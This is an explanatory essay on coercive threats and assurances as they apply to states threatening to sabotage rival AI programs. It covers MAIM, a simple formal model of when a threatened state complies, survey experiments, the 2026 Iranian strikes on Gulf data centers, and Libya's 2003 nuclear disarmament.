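# How a state that threatens to sabotage rival AI programs could promise to spare those that comply

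## Why a threat against AI programs needs a promise attached

Coercion is the use of threats to change what someone else does. In international politics, the state that makes the threat is the coercer, and the state whose behavior it wants to change is the target. Since 2025, a number of strategists have argued that states will threaten to disable a rival's AI projects when those projects come close to a dangerous level of capability. Such a threat can hold the target back only if the target believes that crossing the coercer's line will bring sabotage and that staying behind it will not. The second belief depends on a promise from the same state that is making the threat.

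### The promise inside a threat

A library that warns borrowers it will fine them for late books is using deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. If a borrower has already had a book for a year, threatening him to get it back is compellence, a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what he is doing. Either threat works only if the borrower believes he will be spared if he complies. If he expects the library to charge him for a lost book and cancel his card whether or not he returns the book, he will keep it.

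*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) defines coercive assurance as a pledge not to punish the target once it has met the coercer's demands. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that any coercive threat implies this pledge, even if nobody states it. By his account, "I'm going to kill you" is not a coercive threat, because it demands nothing and offers no way out.

The argument goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about how states bargain with the power to hurt. Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes coercion from brute force. An army can seize a province if the defender is weak enough, but to make him hand it over, the army has to influence his decision. He must expect pain if he refuses and be able to avoid it by complying. "The pain and suffering have to appear contingent on his behavior," Schelling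 writes. If the defender is certain to die whatever he does, the threat may stun him, but it gives him no reason to comply.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that the threat "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it carries the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't." In a footnote, he notes that libraries and tax offices rely on offers of forgiveness when they campaign to recover books and unpaid taxes. He also recalls that his vague threats of anger at home lost all force once one of his children pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

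The distinction between brute force and coercion matters for AI because sabotage can serve either. A state that could wreck every advanced AI project abroad, and had decided to do it, would be using brute force. It would have no use for promises, and its rivals would have no reason to hold back, since doing so would not save them. A state that would rather never attack, and wants its rivals to hold back by choice, is using coercion, so it needs them to believe that holding back will spare their programs.

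Promises are easier to believe in deterrence than in compellence. A deterrer sets a limit and waits, and each day that the target stays within it and goes unharmed confirms the promise. Compellence needs a deadline, and it raises the question of how far the target must go. A state that moves back a mile under threat has to believe it won't be told to move back another. Schelling could think of little besides a long record of keeping one's word that would show this in advance.

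Deterrence can also turn into compellence when it fails. In 1962 the United States warned the Soviet Union not to install weapons in Cuba. The missiles went in anyway, and President Kennedy then had to get them out, which Schelling describes as more complicated. Kennedy's blockade partly resembled deterrence, because the navy took up its position and the Soviet government had to decide whether its ships would keep coming.

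Threats against AI programs fall between deterrence and compellence. "Do not build superintelligence" is a demand to abstain, but the states concerned already have large programs running, and Schelling notes that a threat meant to end an activity already under way has some of the character of compellence. A demand to open data centers to inspectors is compellence outright. Describing threats against AI projects as plain deterrence therefore probably understates how much they depend on the promise.

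A credible promise is even harder to make because restraint in AI would have to last for years. Schelling argues that when compliance means sustained good behavior, the coercer needs some hold on the target after the pressure ends, such as a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. A coercer would therefore want to keep its means of sabotage ready throughout, and the target would have to keep trusting a promise that the coercer could break at any time.

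If the target does not believe the promise, the threat can backfire. Schelling, writing about surprise attack, argues that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. A government that expected sabotage anyway would have similar reasons to speed up its AI program and hide it.

In the counts Pauly collects, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and stronger states in general have succeeded in about 36 percent of their attempts at compellence. Strength is therefore not enough, but these figures don't establish that missing assurance is the reason, since threats also fail when the target thinks they are a bluff, when giving way would weaken it in the next dispute, or when the demand is too large. Pauly bases his case for assurance instead on a close study of four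 nuclear programs, in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He also argues that steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma.

By one count, threats outnumber coercive assurances by an average of thirteen to one in the National Security Strategy documents that the US government has published since 1987. These documents are imperfect evidence, since governments may prefer to give such assurances in private. Still, the imbalance fits Schelling's 1966 complaint that states dwell on what they will do if the other side misbehaves and put too little effort into saying what would satisfy them.

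### What coercive assurance is not

Governments use the word "assurance" in two other ways that are easy to mistake for the promise at issue here. One is a guarantee to an ally, which commits a state to act in the ally's defense, usually by fighting. If the United States pledged to protect data centers in a friendly country, it would be giving this kind of guarantee, but China would not learn from it what its own programs must do to avoid sabotage.

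A state that threatens sabotage cannot honestly make a general statement of peaceful intent, such as "I mean you no harm," of the sort that states put into nonaggression pacts and declarations of neutrality. It intends harm unless the target complies, and it needs the target to believe both the threat and the condition. A joint statement about the peaceful uses of AI might improve relations, but neither side would learn from it which projects the other would attack.

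Pauly also distinguishes coercive assurance from rewards. Lifting a sanction after the target complies ends a punishment, though diplomats often call it a "carrot," as they do aid and trade deals.

His example of a threat without a promise comes from 2003. When the United States invaded Iraq, someone asked a senior Bush administration official what Iran should learn from the war, and the official replied, "Take a number." Iran had little reason to doubt that the United States could carry out the threat, but the official gave its leaders no indication of how they could avoid being attacked.

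### Why strategists expect threats against AI projects

The best-known version of the AI argument is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a 2025 proposal. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them, though neither term has a settled definition yet. The proposal claims that rivals will respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, and that the prospect of sabotage will discourage such bids.

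The newsletter essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an argument for why states would not wait while a rival races toward a strategic monopoly on AI. Their survival is at risk if the rival loses control of what it builds, and also if it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM, they could also easily justify acting against the rival, at home and abroad, as self-preservation. They would be able to act because the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

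MAIM's proponents present all this as a description of the situation the AI powers are already in. It is a forecast of how states will behave, whether or not any government announces a policy.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper by an analyst at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines the forecast premise by premise and finds weak points in it (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It puts the chance of the first premise, that China would come to expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, at about 70 percent. Much of the doubt concerns nuclear weapons. Even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a whole arsenal before its owner noticed, and dozens of surviving warheads might be enough to keep China secure. China would also have to decide to act on its fear, so the chance of the full sequence must be lower than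 70 percent.

MAIM needs a promise because its proponents want to use the threat as leverage. The forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that states could use their ability to disable each other's projects to demand transparency, for example by having AI systems inspect a rival's code and send out a single bit of information, compliant or not. A government that agrees lets a rival's instrument into its most sensitive projects. It benefits only if a "compliant" result protects it from sabotage, and that protection has to come from the state making the threat, because inspection technology can't provide it.

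### What analysts propose and what governments have done

By the end of 2025 the idea had entered the wider debate. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described proposals ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to a policy of military preemption modeled on nuclear deterrence, and urged both camps to be humble (CNAS 2025). In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND Corporation paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead seek stability through a more resilient AI ecosystem, which would presumably leave a saboteur with less to gain.

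The proposal that drew the most attention appeared in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already here and asks what the United States and China would do. One of his nine recommendations is that Washington use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI.

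The press coverage was blunter. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the website Futurism, described a plan to bomb China's data centers. Wilkins quotes a passage from the analysis in which a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and another suggesting that cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation. Stokes is much more wary of bombing. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports Stokes's judgment that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes still wants the government to plan for strikes, and at an online event urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others, to start working out what intelligence they would need to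 justify them.

None of the nine recommendations sets out what China would have to do to avoid an intervention. The closest is a call for diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, where officials could at least state those conditions. Stokes also warns that there may be no clear or visible moment when AGI arrives. That would make it hard for either government to know whether a program had crossed a line, and they could disagree about whether it had.

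These are analysts' views, and they commit neither government. The official step that Stokes points to came in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes, writing three months later, thought this had improved the prospects for AI diplomacy. But an instruction to open a channel falls well short of an agreement about which AI programs each side would leave alone.

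After the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran's first waves of retaliation included drone attacks on data centers run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. The fullest account of the damage comes from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike nearby damaged Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Another strike damaged the Bahrain operation in April. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have targeted an Oracle facility in the Emirates, but AGSI records only slight harm at Oracle, from interception shrapnel that hit a building in Dubai. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure Show Why the World Needs New Technological Alliances*, the March attacks immediately shut down banking apps across the Emirates, and payment firms and a ride-hailing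 service also failed.

Iran was retaliating in wartime, not enforcing a limit on anyone's AI capability, so the episode is weak evidence for MAIM's forecast. It does show that a state under attack will treat such buildings as targets, and analysts have seen a coercive purpose in it. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026) that Iran meant to show how many ways it could raise the cost of a direct conflict. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, written for the Middle East Institute, that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI, and that it failed.

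CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* recounts that Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the Emirates, Qatar and Israel. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait had kept more distance from Washington, and Iran attacked them less fiercely. That looks a little like an unspoken assurance that states that stayed out of the war would suffer less. But the Amazon infrastructure that ran the Gulf's banking and civil services was also processing targeting data for American military operations, and the United States had not meaningfully consulted the Gulf governments before its strikes began. A government in that position could not easily have made its data centers safe by behaving well, because it did not control the use that made them worth hitting.

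In any standoff over AI, the United States may have to weigh a rival's promise to spare American AI programs as well as make a promise of its own. Experts told Axios that American data centers could be vulnerable to physical strikes and cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it lost in a war.

Suppose a government threatened AI programs that cross some line, and sincerely meant to leave the others alone. What would it have to do, beyond saying so, to convince a rival?

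## Working out whether a threatened state would comply

What would convince a rival depends on what its leaders consider when they decide whether to concede. Theorists of coercion usually model that decision as a short tree. The coercer makes a threat, and the target concedes or defies. If the target defies, the coercer either punishes it or backs down. If the target concedes, the tree ends, on the assumption that peace follows. Pauly adds a step after the concession, in which the coercer again chooses whether to punish. The target anticipates that choice when deciding whether to concede.

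Governments have sometimes wanted to punish a target even after it gave in. The usual game tree omits this possibility because punishing also harms the punisher and seems pointless once the target has complied. In 1975, Cambodia seized the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, as a lesson to other would-be hostage-takers. A state may also negotiate as cover for an attack, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept sending diplomats to negotiate with the United States after deciding on war. A target usually can't tell at the outset whether the coercer would spare it if it complied.

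### The bet a target makes

According to Pauly, a target weighs the value of the stake, the credibility and severity of the threat, and the chance of being punished despite complying. For a state with an AI program, five quantities are enough to calculate this tradeoff.

- p is the chance that the coercer strikes if the target defies it and crosses the threshold.
- q is the chance that the coercer strikes even though the target complied.
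- L is what the target loses in a strike.
- V is what the target gains if it crosses the threshold and no strike comes.
- K is what its program is worth if it stays below the threshold and no strike comes.

All five are the target's own estimates. A coercer may know that it would never sabotage a compliant program, but if the target's leaders think there is a one-in-three chance that it would, then q is one in three.

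A target that complies keeps K with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so it can expect (1 − q)K − qL. A target that defies can expect (1 − p)V − pL. It complies when the first amount is larger, which rearranges to:

(p − q)L + (1 − q)K > (1 − p)V

The first term on the left is the safety the target gains by complying, and the second is the program it gets to keep. The right side is the value of trying to cross the line without being sabotaged.

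The damage L affects the target's decision only through the gap between p and q. If the target thinks a strike is equally likely whether or not it complies, L has no effect, and the coercer gains nothing by making the strike more destructive. The target then complies only if K is larger than V, in which case it would have complied without a threat.

A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to comply, and two historical cases come close to this. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that when American forces crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong concluded that war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed later American promises of restraint. In another scholar's account, Germany resumed submarine attacks on American ships in early 1917 because its leaders believed the United States would enter the war anyway. Either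 government could have made its decision without doubting American power.

### When a stronger threat backfires

Some invented numbers illustrate the inequality. Let L be 100, V be 200 and K be 40, and suppose the target puts p at 0.7 and q at 0.3. The left side is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 68, and the right side is 0.3 × 200 = 60. The left side is slightly larger, so the target complies.

Now suppose the coercer tries to look tougher by moving forces forward, having officials make speeches about the rival's AI program, and giving commanders more freedom to act. The target raises p to 0.8, but it also starts to suspect that the attack is coming even if it complies, and raises q to 0.7. The left side falls to 22 and the right side to 40, so the target defies the coercer even though it finds the threat more believable.

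This is the assurance dilemma, and Pauly describes two ways it arises. The first is gradual. As a coercer grows stronger, its threats become more believable, but there is also less to stop it from hurting a target that has already given in. The second comes at particular moments, when a coercer does something that strengthens its threat but reduces its control over whether the punishment happens. For example, a leader who rallies allies and a legislature behind a threat may find that they won't let him call it off.

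A stronger threat can still work, provided the promise weakens slowly enough. In the example, the target complies as long as q is below about 0.36 when p is 0.7, or below about 0.57 when p is 0.8. The stronger threat backfired because q rose by 0.4, when the target could tolerate a rise of only about 0.27. In general, each percentage point added to p raises the limit on q by (L + V)/(L + K) percentage points, which with these numbers is a little over two.

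Pauly calls compliance a "concession gamble" for this reason. No strong state can make a perfectly believable promise never to punish, and targets accept larger risks when the punishment for defiance is worse. In the example, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.7, the coercer could get the target to comply again by raising L above 280, nearly three times the original damage. This works only because p is still 0.1 higher than q.

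### What happens to beliefs when the coercer is stronger

How fast q rises with p is an empirical question, and an experiment has measured something close to it. In March 2018, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025 (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, China will put pressure on American forces in the East China Sea.

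The researchers varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Respondents also read about a 2020 deal in which China and Vietnam split the Paracel Islands. Some were told that China had kept to the deal for five years, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Everyone then rated how likely China was to contest the American military presence if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave in. These ratings correspond roughly to p and q.

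Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the promise by about 0.2 points. So the assurance dilemma appeared, but the loss was only about half the gain, and on balance respondents who faced a stronger China were less willing to resist. If points on such a scale behaved like probabilities, which is a generous assumption, q would rise about half as fast as p. That is well below the rate at which the stronger threat backfires in the example above.

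Cebul and colleagues warn against applying that ratio to other crises. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to follow through, which left plenty of room for extra power to make the threat more convincing. If everybody already believes a state's threats, extra power adds little to them and can still make its promise to spare those that comply less believable. The researchers suspect that the United States is in this position.

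The Vietnam deal had a larger effect on belief in the promise. When China had kept its word, respondents' belief in its promise was about 0.35 points higher, and their belief in its threat hardly changed. They were also about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. This is the most encouraging result for a would-be coercer because it suggests that a reputation for restraint can lower q without lowering p.

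The respondents were members of the public, not heads of government, and the crisis they considered concerned islands. The researchers expect officials to draw the same kinds of inference, perhaps to a different degree. Neither fact on its own explained more than about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers, and the two together, with controls such as party and age, explained only 5 to 10 percent. Respondents also had a clear precedent, a similar dispute with the same coercer five years earlier. No government yet has a record of threatening AI programs and then sparing those that complied, so a target would have to judge the coercer by what it did in other fields.

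### If halting costs as much as a strike

Under the inequality, the target has some reason to comply as long as K is worth something. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, doubt that it is. They argue that a state loses its AI program whether it halts development or suffers a sabotage attack. Even a believable threat might then fail to deter.

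Setting K to zero models a mild form of this objection. The table gives the highest q at which the target in the example would still comply, with L at 100 and V at 200.

| Chance of a strike after defiance (p) | Highest tolerable q if K = 40 | Highest tolerable q if K = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

At p = 0.7, the tolerable risk falls from about 0.36 to 0.10 if the compliant program has no value to the target. At p = 0.6, such a target would defy the coercer even if it completely trusted the coercer's promise.

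The objection is even stronger if taken literally. If the target of a strike loses only its program, a state that has already given up its program has nothing more to lose, so L is also zero. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and no threat works unless the strike is certain. The RAND argument therefore depends on how much of its program a compliant state keeps and how much harm a strike does beyond the program itself.

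A small K is especially troublesome because the coercer's restraint has to last. Suppose a target puts the risk of a strike on its compliant program at 5 percent a year. After two years the total risk is just under 10 percent, about the most that a target with K at zero would bear at p = 0.7. With K at 40, the limit is higher, and the total stays within it for eight years. This calculation is crude because it treats a strike in the eighth year as no better than one in the first, but it shows how quickly a small yearly risk can add up to the most a target will bear. Pauly adds that targets care most about the near term. If they trust the coercer not to strike as soon as they have complied, they may accept a bargain that they doubt will last.

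Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, answers the objection with Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Threats can be tied to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The rival may then choose a safer route. If it presses on, it has to spend money protecting its projects, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses to negotiate or let others see its projects, other states will learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting all this would keep seeking dominance.

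Only the first of these points really answers the objection. If the threshold is an intelligence recursion, a state can comply and keep its data centers, its models and the income they earn, so K may be large. The costs of protection reduce V, which helps, but they fall on a state that has already chosen to defy. The remaining point, about learning the rival's intentions, describes what other states could do after deterrence has failed.

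It is less clear that anyone can draw the line so narrowly. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI capabilities tend to advance together. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whether or not its developers wanted that, so a line around autonomous research might have to include much of ordinary frontier development. MIRI recommends moving the line back to things outsiders can see, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. That line would be easier to monitor, but MIRI accepts that it would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of the benefits. The target would then have less to keep, so coercers who want a clear line may have to settle for a low K.

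A coercer could try to make up the difference with rewards. MIRI suggests research on sharing the benefits of AI alongside threats, and in the model a shared benefit adds to K. But the target collects it only if no strike comes. When q is 0.7, a reward counts for only 30 percent of its value, so the coercer in the example would have to raise K from 40 to more than 100 to get compliance back. Pauly makes a similar complaint about side payments, which he thinks don't address the reasons for suspicion.

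### Threats that no promise can rescue

Even if the target fully trusts the promise, so that q is zero, it may still defy. In the example, it would then comply only if p, the probability of a strike if it defies, is above about 0.53. The required probability rises with the value of the prize, so if V is 1,000 instead of 200, p has to be above 0.87.

For superintelligence, the prize V could be very large. MIRI notes that the MAIM paper describes the stakes as total, with permanent dominance on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other, and argues that delaying a rival may not be enough to deter it. The model assumes that a strike leaves the target with no chance of V. If the target expects to recover and still collect more than about a third of the prize, it will defy at p = 0.7 even when q is zero. MIRI concludes that threats would probably have to cover other assets as well as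 AI projects, which would raise both L and the danger of a wider war.

The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which players act out a crisis between the United States and China. In these exercises, players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, both projects slowed down, and no form of attack halted either one. The exercises were few and had few players, but if both sides routinely sabotage each other, the target can expect some damage whatever it does. That raises q without giving the target any more reason to fear crossing the line.

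There are also doubts about p. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and destroying a rival's program may not be feasible. These doubts apply most to open attacks on data centers. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, so a state might be more willing to try it, though it would probably also do less damage.

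Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, raises further doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack. He proposes that the two countries formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, but admits that they trust each other too little for such promises to be enough.

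Mazarr's pledge would protect a program whatever the program did, so it isn't coercive assurance. In the model, it lowers both p and q toward zero, so the target stays below the threshold only if K is worth more than V. Mazarr accepts this because he expects V to be small. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps over a fairly long time, so no single step offers lasting dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a sudden leap. Much of the disagreement over whether to threaten at all comes from these different views of V, which a better promise would not settle.

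### When the promise is necessary

Kydd and McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) uses a game-theoretic model of two states in a dispute to examine whether a threat always needs an explicit promise. In the model, threats are useful very often, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a state that makes a threat can get a better deal within that range. Such promises, or assurances, are necessary only where war would break out without them, which happens when power is shifting between the two sides or when they don't value the compromises between them highly enough.

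This is a real challenge to the view that every failed threat lacked a promise. Quarrels over a border or a tariff often have plenty of acceptable compromises, so a state may do well enough by threatening without making an explicit promise. A dispute over superintelligence seems to meet both exceptions, because a state that stops while others go on expects to grow weaker, and if the prize is total dominance, half of it may not be worth much.

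Cebul and colleagues note that promises work in the model because leaders suffer politically at home for breaking public ones, and they doubt that the damage is always large. This is a weakness when the model is applied to AI, because a government that sabotages a rival in secret might suffer no damage, since its public may never find out.

Shifting power also exposes a tension in the case for MAIM. To help explain why states will feel forced to threaten sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. But a state that gives in to the threat must also believe an assurance, from the rival that could sabotage it. If governments generally disbelieve rivals who could ruin them, q is high, and the threats that MAIM depends on will mostly produce defiance.

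The two promises do differ in one respect. A state with sole control of a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from anybody, so nothing would hold it to its word. Under MAIM, each side's projects remain visible and vulnerable to the other, so a state that broke its promise could expect sabotage in return. Pauly thinks this should make threats between equals more reassuring. This is probably the best defense of MAIM against the charge of inconsistency, but it holds only while the two sides stay roughly level, and it offers little to a weak state facing a strong one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models.

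### Fifteen concessions in twenty-one attempts

Threats against nuclear programs are the closest historical parallel, because complying with them also means giving up something the state believes will keep it safe. Pauly counts 34 states that took some interest in nuclear weapons, 14 of which faced economic or military threats over their programs. Of 21 such attempts at coercion, 15 produced a concession, a success rate of 71 percent, compared with an average of about 35 percent for coercion in other fields.

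The rate depends on generous rules for what counts as a concession. Any concession that threats brought about counts, such as closing a facility, canceling a purchase, handing over equipment or admitting inspectors. It still counts if the state kept its expertise or changed its mind a few years later. Hiding a program does not count. Under these rules, South Africa conceded in 1977, when it was under pressure over a nuclear test site in the Kalahari, even though it went on to build a secret arsenal. Four more of the 15 concessions have end dates, one each for Taiwan and North Korea and two for Iran. A state trying to keep a rival's AI program below a threshold for a decade would not consider all of these successes.

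Pauly also leaves out the Soviet, French, Chinese and Indian programs, where governments considered coercion but decided against it, and the Syrian program, which Israel bombed in 2007 without first giving Syria a chance to concede. If all five counted as failures, threats would still have worked in 15 of 26 cases, more than half. The finding that threats against nuclear programs work fairly often seems reasonably secure, even if 71 percent is too high.

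This success rate doesn't show how much believable promises contributed. Pauly says it is no evidence for or against the assurance dilemma, and he uses the count to choose which cases to study closely. One difficulty is that the cases are self-selected, since only determined governments risk seeking a bomb and coercers may mainly pressure those they expect to give way.

The selection effect that matters most for assurance is that broken promises will be rare in the record even if targets fear them constantly, because a coercer that nobody believes gets no concession and so never has the chance to go back on its word. A threatened government can therefore learn very little from the scarcity of such cases about how far to trust the state threatening it. Pauly nonetheless lists Libya, Iran, Ukraine and, by some accounts, Iraq as victims of broken assurances. Each had considered its own version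 of q and decided that the gamble was worth taking.

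## Libya: what it was promised for disarming, and what followed

On December 19, 2003, Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. In March 2011, American, British and French aircraft began bombing his forces, and by the end of October he was dead. Whether this broke a promise depends on what Britain and the United States had told him.

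### A program made mostly of purchases

Qaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and started a nuclear weapons program the next year. According to Pauly, his representatives tried to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan and India, but none would sell. Libya then spent three decades buying equipment that its few trained scientists struggled to use. By the late 1990s its main supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold his country's nuclear technology on the black market. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid him between $100 million and $200 million for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for use in a bomb. Khan also supplied a Chinese warhead design. By the end of 2002 Libya had only one working group of nine centrifuges and had tested it without uranium gas inside.

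The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. She writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that some told her the program had never amounted to much and that Libya had got a lot out of the deal. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the program's last director, Matuq Matuq, said they had been five years from a weapon. She considers that estimate clearly unrealistic, but Qaddafi had to decide based on what his own people told him, and if he believed the estimate, he thought he was giving up a great deal.

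### The approach through British intelligence

From 1986, when American aircraft bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin nightclub, until about 1998, no promise could have helped because the United States wanted Qaddafi gone. The bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 hardened that position. In 1998 Britain and the United States offered to deal with Lockerbie first. If Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, the United Nations would lift its sanctions, while American sanctions would stay in place over the weapons programs. Libya delivered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

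The Libyan government later said it went further partly because the Lockerbie settlement had convinced it that the two powers had no "secret agenda" against it. It said this in an account of the 2003 deal that the Guardian obtained and the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reprints.

In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan foreign intelligence, told MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. They asked the British to bring in the Americans. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) gives a concise chronology of what followed. William Tobey served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff and interviewed nine former officials, five of whom had negotiated with the Libyans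 at length, so his account gives the coercers' side.

Bush gave the negotiations to the CIA. Stephen Kappes, a senior officer in its clandestine service, and a British colleague met the Libyans in Europe in April, May and August. The Libyans wanted a sign of good faith first, but Kappes answered that the United States would offer nothing until it could verify that the weapons programs were gone. In September Qaddafi received the two men in an office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He ranted for almost fifteen minutes, then said calmly that he wanted to "clean the file." He still refused inspections but said that "visits" by experts might be possible.

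### Showing Libya what its opponents already knew

Admitting to his weapons programs might have gotten Qaddafi attacked. The United States had just invaded Iraq over weapons that Saddam Hussein denied having, and a Libyan admission would give it a better case for a second war. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," Qaddafi told his foreign minister, in Pauly's account.

Confessing is less dangerous for a state if the other side already has the evidence and has chosen not to use it. American and British spies had penetrated Khan's network, and in the autumn of 2003 they learned that a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With German and Italian cooperation, they brought the ship into the Italian port of Taranto in early October. Authorities there removed five containers holding thousands of parts, which the manifest listed as used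 machine parts, and the ship then sailed on to Libya.

The two governments could have used the seizure to make a public case against Qaddafi. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, knew about the ship but not about the talks, and planned a press conference to celebrate. CIA director George Tenet stopped him. Instead, on October 7, the British privately told Musa Kusa what they had found. Libya agreed to admit American and British experts, who arrived within two weeks.

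During that visit the Libyans were open about their missiles and chemical weapons but still claimed that their nuclear program was for energy. On November 20 Kappes gave Kusa a CD with a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the program in February 2002. In a Libyan transcript that British journalists found after the regime fell, Kappes remarks that in other circumstances Secretary of State Colin Powell might have talked about such information at the United Nations. Kappes then returned to the goal of restoring relations, in effect combining a threat with a promise. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and surrendered the warhead design.

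Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the *BBC China* had reassured his father that London and Washington were not looking for a pretext. He had a motive to say this, since a regime that had just surrendered its weapons would rather claim to have found friends than admit its enemies had caught it. Tobey offers another possible explanation. He thinks the evidence probably convinced Tripoli that the program could never have succeeded, which would have made defiance less attractive whatever Libya thought of the promise. The timing fits both explanations.

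The disclosures also carried a risk for the coercers. The CIA had warned its informants that Khan would probably suspect a mole if it seized the ship, and it went ahead knowing it might lose its best sources on his network.

### Keeping other officials out

The Libyans wanted to be sure they were dealing with people who could deliver what they promised. They insisted on meeting a senior official who was not an undercover intelligence officer, and Britain sent a high-ranking diplomat with a letter from Prime Minister Tony Blair. For the final round in London in December, the White House sent Robert Joseph of the National Security Council staff, partly to show that Bush supported the deal.

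Tenet told Powell about the opening only in September, and Bolton, who had wanted Bush to name Libya as part of the "axis of evil," learned of the agreement only after it was announced. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, later heard that the negotiators had feared American hard-liners would wreck the talks. Britain and the United States also did not tell Israel about the talks, although Israel could, with difficulty, have struck Libya by itself. Before the April meeting in Geneva, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak happened to walk into the hotel breakfast room where Kappes was waiting, and Kappes's British colleague hurried out to steer the Libyans to another floor.

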